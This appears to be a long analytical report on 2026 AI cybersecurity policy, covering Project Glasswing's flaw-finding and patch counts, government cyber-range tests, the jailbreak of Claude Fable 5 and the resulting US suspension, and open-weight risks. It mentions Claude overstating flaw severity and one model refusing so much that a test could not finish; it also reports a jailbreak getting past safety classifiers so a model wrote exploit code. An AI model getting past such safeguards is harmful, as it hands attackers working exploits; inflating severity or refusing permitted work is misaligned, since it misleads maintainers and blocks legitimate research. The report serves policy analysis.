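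Their historical example is electricity, which brought factory owners little gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned whole factories around it. Dangerous uses of a technology spread even more slowly, because failures have serious consequences and regulators intervene. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting doctors' own decisions.

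From this Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should build resilience and reduce uncertainty. They argue that drastic restrictions meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They do not claim certainty, and their argument does not cover military AI.

Data on ordinary workplaces mostly support them. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had not risen from 37 per cent.

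Capability is moving much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, completed 23 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October. The company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing some kinds of code, which fits the claim that applications lag behind methods. But a lab can use a model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt it.

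Average adoption is also the wrong measure for some harms, because a few people can cause them. One group of criminals defrauded Arup, and one consultant called thousands of voters. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a fraudster only needs a model that is cheaper than a trained con artist. Organisations change slowly, which protects patients from bad software but also delays defences. Pupils can start using a chatbot well before their school has rewritten its assessments.

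Individuals adapted fastest where they could act alone, like the Ferrari executive and the teachers who moved exams back into the classroom. Institutions adapted quickly when they could extend an existing rule, as with the robocall law, or already had someone to hold liable, as with the British banks. Neither has found a reliable way to recognise a cloned voice by ear, to catch a chatbot's wrong answer about voting before someone acts on it, or, even after four years of experience with public chatbots, to tell whether a pupil did the homework.

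## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders a model first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and Anthropic concluded that people who maintain the world's software would have less time to adjust than the four years schools have had with ChatGPT. Selected organisations would get the model first, so that they could repair their software before other models with the same skill appeared. Developers call giving a model only to vetted users trusted access, and Anthropic named its programme Project Glasswing.

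Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the computer.

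Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability to write code and reason. The company did not yet have safeguards that could block hacking without blocking other uses, so people outside the programme could not use the model for ordinary work either. That changed when Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5.

### How a head start should work

An attacker needs a flaw, a way to exploit it, and a victim who has not installed the patch. A model like Mythos Preview makes it easy to find flaws and ways to exploit them. If only defenders have it, they can find and fix flaws in their own code and send out patches, so attackers who get a similar model later will have fewer flaws to find. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills.

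The plan resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the finder of a single flaw chooses the deadline. The partners' deadline depended on how fast rival labs were advancing, and nobody knew when it would come. The delay was worthwhile only if defenders used it to repair flaws, so the number they repaired matters more than the number the model found.

### From candidate flaws to patches

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes its progress on them. Its first update, on 22 May, reported that the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Human experts then had to confirm each one. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the candidates rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were confirmed as high or critical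 severity.

Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be written up and reported. Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were still within the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw, some projects patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded.

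Companies that searched their own code did better. After a month, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6. A company like Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code and can change it without asking anyone, though Anthropic gave no total for how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed.

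The same difference appeared with weaker models. In May Anthropic gave business customers access to Claude Security, a scanning tool that runs on a public model. The customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, again mostly because they were repairing their own code.

### Two counts of repaired flaws

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the public totals for 22 May, which Anthropic updated on 2 November. The totals cover open-source flaws of every severity.

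| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent. But the number of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, because Anthropic reported flaws much faster than projects patched them. Projects patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about three a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, though many of the reports will turn out not to need a patch.

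A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a harsher figure of 217 fixed flaws and called the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, took its figure from a ledger that Anthropic keeps separately from the dashboard. The ledger has an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a code computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match.

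VulnCheck counted 217 ledger entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard figure of 629 includes every reported flaw that a project has since patched, whether or not the project answered the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that the 629 include the 217.

The reason the other 412 lack that status is less clear. Anthropic's disclosure delay cannot explain most of the gap. Anthropic usually keeps a flaw's details secret for about 45 days after a patch so that users can install it, which could delay some entries. But in September the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws and the dashboard 421, and eight weeks later the ledger had gained only 15. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noted that Anthropic updated the ledger in infrequent batches, so some entries may be out of date. The higher figure is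 probably closer to the truth, though Anthropic relies partly on its own scans to find unannounced patches. Both figures count released patches, which many users may not have installed.

Garrity, who also wrote the November analysis, misread the large number of duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matched the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. He had better evidence in September, when he found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Several groups now search the same code with similar tools. In the November figures, about 28,000 candidates had neither gone to an outside firm for checking nor reached the projects.

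VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic, and argued that the danger had been exaggerated. The low number might equally mean that defenders had closed the flaws in time. Attackers never use most published flaws, so the low number is weak evidence for either view.

All of these counts leave out the partners' own software. Microsoft or Cisco can find a flaw in its products and patch it without telling anyone, so outsiders can see only the part of the programme that depended on volunteers, which is probably the slowest part.

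### The load on volunteers

Many open-source projects depend on maintainers, often unpaid, who review every proposed change. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports from other people.

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, only a sixth of the total, and Anthropic counts 94.2 per cent of those reviewed as real flaws. That figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Claude also tended to overstate how serious the flaws were. Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers.

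In October Anthropic began letting maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the company had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. By 2 November it had cut its count of such reports to 3,225, after withdrawing some and finding that many others were duplicates, each of which could have taken a maintainer an evening to check.

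Curl, a program that countless devices use to transfer data over the internet, shows what this work involves. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report of five findings from Mythos Preview, all described as confirmed. After hours of checking, his team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. In November Stenberg said that Anthropic had sent 45 reports in all. Of the 34 published by then, the project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and left nine undecided. Curl is old and many people have examined it, so other projects may get more from their reports.

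Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. The project made the change to save its volunteers' time, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can now read about these flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

Hurried repairs can also fail. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* describes a study by Oren Yomtov of Terra Security, who searched public records for patches that a later notice called incomplete or easy to bypass. The share of such patches among open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub rose about eightfold in 2026 after years at a low, steady rate. In March, developers of the email program Roundcube blocked links to private network addresses, but attackers could write the same addresses in other ways. The developers needed three more patches,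 in May, July and August, to close the gaps.

Yomtov's study did not test whether AI-found flaws caused the increase. Overworked maintainers may have written worse patches, or more people may have been checking patches with better tools. A bad patch is harmful in either case, because attackers can use it to find the flaw while users believe they are safe.

In March, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million to help maintainers handle reports, according to the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington. Anthropic later added a $35 million fund of Claude credits, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits help a project write patches faster, but they do not pay volunteers to review them.

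### Who got protection, and who decided

Anthropic alone chose which organisations would get the model. A private company therefore held a tool for breaking into most of the world's computers and decided whose software would be made safe first. Hospitals, small firms and most foreign governments had no access in April. They benefited only if their suppliers were partners, or if they installed patches that a partner or volunteer had written for software they used.

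In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said it had looked for organisations whose software was so widely used that an attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to protect the most people with few members, but it gives lower priority to a small country's health service than to an American software supplier.

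Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. It said it was working to release them widely, but that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In April it had suggested that an independent body with public- and private-sector members might eventually take over this kind of work. By October security professionals could apply for one of three tiers of access, though Anthropic still decided who qualified.

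The White House, by contrast, urged Anthropic in late April not to give more organisations access because of national security concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. Each additional organisation is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model, so wider access would be fairer but less secure.

OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Anthropic did have something to gain, since the announcement advertised its model's abilities and partners would pay for use once the free credits ran out. Garrity also suspected a marketing campaign, and the severity ratings that maintainers later cut by almost half give that suspicion some support. But Mozilla's repairs were real, and a government institute's tests confirmed that the model could do things no earlier model had done.

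OpenAI also restricted its models. By early May it was offering vetted defenders versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails through a programme called Trusted Access, and was helping government agencies and allied countries to join. The public could use GPT-5.5, but with strict limits on hacking. So OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that the unrestricted model was too dangerous to release to everyone, but they disagreed about whether safeguards were good enough to release a restricted version to the public.

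OpenAI's approach spread the benefits much more widely, but it depended on the safeguards. Attackers try to get past these with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer a request it should refuse. In September OpenAI reported that its newer model Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors accounts and restricts risky ones further, so a successful jailbreak might be of limited use to an attacker. Still, the 59 per cent figure suggests that Anthropic's doubts in the spring were reasonable.

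### How long the head start lasted

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured their hacking ability throughout the year. Its hardest tests are ranges, simulated company networks that a model must break into and take over through a long series of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial site. Both are small and weakly defended, and the model starts with access to the network.

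| Result reported | Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
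| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, with two successes in ten runs to Mythos Preview's three, a difference that could easily be chance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on separate expert-level tasks, with 71.4 per cent to 68.6.

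OpenAI had a similar model after about three weeks, whereas Anthropic had expected a head start of at least six months. The head start over attackers lasted longer, because OpenAI also limited what the public could do with its model. To use such a model freely, a criminal would have needed a working jailbreak, a stolen model or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

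In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long that last route would take. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks and as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the ranges. The delay was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Researchers use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability in cheap or open-weight models.

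If the same delay held for Mythos Preview, freely available models would have matched its skills between August and November. AISI warned that open-weight developers might not repeat such a large jump so quickly. If they did, the buffer ended with only about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws patched. The buffer would have been long enough for Mozilla, which fixed its flaws within weeks, but far too short for most volunteer projects. Some organisations also take months to install a patch after its release.

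AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Each stronger model is likely to find flaws that the last one missed, as happened at Mozilla, so a single head start protects software only against models like the one defenders used. Giving defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic now does through its access tiers, makes more sense than a single early release.

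On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The goal was to take control of the administrator's account in a fictional company's research network. Both Astra models did this without human help in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

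AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team. But he called it a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their risks. In April AISI had found only that a model could beat a small network with weak defences. Less than eight months later, a model could work out its own way into a hardened network.

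## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: when the US government held back models

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because the company lacked safeguards that could block hacking without blocking ordinary work. On 9 June 2026, believing it had built them, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had the new safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, was available only to the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing. Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to both. Two weeks after that, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to approved customers.

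| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both | |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign user, and Anthropic switches both models off for everyone | |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI opens a preview to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls | |
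| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 9 July | | OpenAI releases the models to everyone |

The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. These delays were short compared with the years a new drug takes to reach patients, though a drug company knows in advance what it has to prove.

### The safety margin

Fable 5 relied heavily on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. At launch, they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

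An engineer repairing a program and an attacker planning to break into it may make the same request, so no classifier can separate them perfectly. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would pass. The company calls this a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

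Suppose users send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. On a lenient setting, a classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones (999). On a strict setting, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones (4,995). The strict setting stops nine more harmful requests but raises 3,996 more false alarms, or 444 for each extra harmful request stopped. It is the better choice if one harmful answer does more than 444 times as much damage as one false alarm. Montazerhodjat and Lo used the same reasoning to lower the pass mark for cancer drugs, but they treated wrongly rejecting a drug as the worse mistake.

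The margin also weakens jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier only reaches requests that are probably harmless, and has to get much further to reach a working attack. The most serious jailbreak is a universal one, a single method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. Outside testers invited by Anthropic found none in more than 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

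At launch the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but the false alarms were unevenly spread. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist may rarely have had an answer from the new model, while a novelist would hardly have noticed the classifiers. Anthropic planned to offer selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry limits.

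### The jailbreak and the order

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models.

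The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent his order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It took effect at once and required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

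The government's fullest public account came from David Sacks, a White House adviser, in posts quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had earlier tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. If true, that would be a better reason for an export control than the jailbreak, but Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter.

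Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested weaker, publicly available models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws. All eight models it asked to demonstrate the exploit did so, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, concluded that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

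These tests are good evidence about the flaws Amazon found, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked in a model that could hack better than any other on sale. Officials who heard that Friday that someone had got past the model's safeguards could not have known what else was possible, so a short suspension while experts checked was defensible. The FAA, by contrast, had let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, and a second crash killed 157 people.

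The order matched the danger poorly, though. It left GPT-5.5 on sale, even though that model could do everything Amazon had shown Fable 5 doing. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to do the security work the jailbreak unlocked, so it took a tool away from people repairing software. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release a new one, because nobody knows how to prevent jailbreaks completely. GPT-5.6 supports this argument, because the government cleared it in July even though many hacking jailbreaks worked on its flagship version, Sol.

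The government withdrew the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier gave ordinary programmers more false alarms for little extra safety.

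### Short notice and no published standard

Anthropic learned of the order when it took effect. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The government did not publish the letter, which became public four days later when Bloomberg obtained a copy. No published standard specified how bad a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. By contrast, when the FAA finds an aircraft design unsafe, its order binds every operator of that model.

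The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, and it can send a single company a letter requiring a licence for a particular export. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

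Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export, because the model stays on the company's computers and the user abroad receives only an answer. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it. The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, since the department's rules do not treat a technology as released merely because someone could extract it. The order also covered foreigners from every country, including allies, while the second provision applies to particular countries.

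Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The courts never ruled on it. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped the case once the controls were lifted.

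Nobody has measured how much harm the suspension did, or whether it prevented an attack. Customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, which limited the harm. The damage to trust may last longer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. The suspension may therefore have encouraged the spread of powerful models outside American control.

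### The claim of political motive

Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the June order. In August a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling concerned the export controls.

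There is also evidence against a political motive. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* quotes a person familiar with that request as saying officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but according to Sacks, the government had first made a request, which Anthropic refused.

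Politics may have influenced the decision, but the public evidence doesn't show that politics caused it. If the government had published a standard, outsiders could have checked whether it treated the two companies alike.

### How the government limited GPT-5.6

The request to OpenAI was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. Two White House offices made the request, and Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested the model first. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed customers, and officials gave feedback on the names. It also reports the objection that an informal system with no published criteria or appeal lets the government decide which companies may sell.

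OpenAI complied, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI loses sales while a model is held back, so it has a financial interest in this view. But its point about defenders is consistent with the evidence from Glasswing, where most of the unrepaired flaws were in software whose maintainers had the least help.

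The preview was still gentler than the order to Anthropic, because nobody lost a tool they already depended on and officials could test the model before its public release. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the release after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. Officials published neither the tests nor the results, so other labs could not learn from them what counts as safe enough.

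### Voluntary access or an aviation-style regulator

On 2 June, ten days before the government wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a more orderly procedure. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

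The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such organisations had no access to Mythos Preview in April. The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Lutnick's licence requirement did not break that clause, because he relied on export law, but it gave labs little reason to trust the promise.

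Early access would probably not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government helped test the safeguards before release, as part of thousands of hours of testing by several groups. Amazon still found a jailbreak. A review before release therefore also needs a rule for what happens when someone finds a problem after release.

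Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for stronger regulation in an essay published on 10 June. Under his proposal, which was modelled on aviation regulation, a qualified third party would have to test powerful models before release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four dangers the tests would cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

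Such a law would have told Anthropic in advance what it had to show and given it a way to contest a refusal. But while aviation regulators could derive their limit on catastrophic failures from the accident record, there is no comparable record for AI models, and a new model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked. A testing law would also favour large labs such as Amodei's if the tests were expensive.

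Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would score how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. Because the companies drafting the scale also sell the models, a government has reason to check the scores itself.

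Rules about release also don't cover models that a lab uses only internally. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, has made this point, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, calls internal use a blind spot in many earlier proposals. Withholding Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 from customers would not have prevented harm from the developer's own use of the same model.

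### What the government has adopted since

In early August the administration agreed on the voluntary framework with the leading AI companies but did not publish it. Nolan's sources describe a review of up to 30 days for closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either criterion. The company's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review, so the framework would partly cover internal use.

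The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. Smaller labs fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot work. Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, also objected, calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would move the oversight to a civilian body.

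On 29 September the White House and six companies signed a one-page accord that relies on the companies to police themselves. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

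The accord goes further than a review before release because it applies inside the companies as well as to the models they sell. But none of its four layers covers when the government may block a model or take one off the market. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable 5, he reserved the right to restore them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Doing so would again depend on a reading of export law that no court has tested.

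## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be recalled

The US government could take Fable 5 away from its users in one evening because the model's weights, its trained parameters, had never left computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, people could have kept running their own copies, and no order could have reached them all. For example, after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

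### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, can monitor requests, add filters, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot see how they use it. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. AISI, the British testing institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when a model has dangerous abilities.

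A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but users can often undo this training, and some developers do little of it. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

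Closed models are vulnerable too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But Google and xAI can fix the models they host, while Z.ai cannot fix the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

The developer's loss of control also attracts many users. Once a business has downloaded a model it depends on, nobody else can change or withdraw that copy, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access to that model for 19 days in June.

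### The arguments over openness

In July more than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and that customers keep control of their data. A hospital, for example, could analyse patient records without sending them to a supplier. Competition also lowers prices. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

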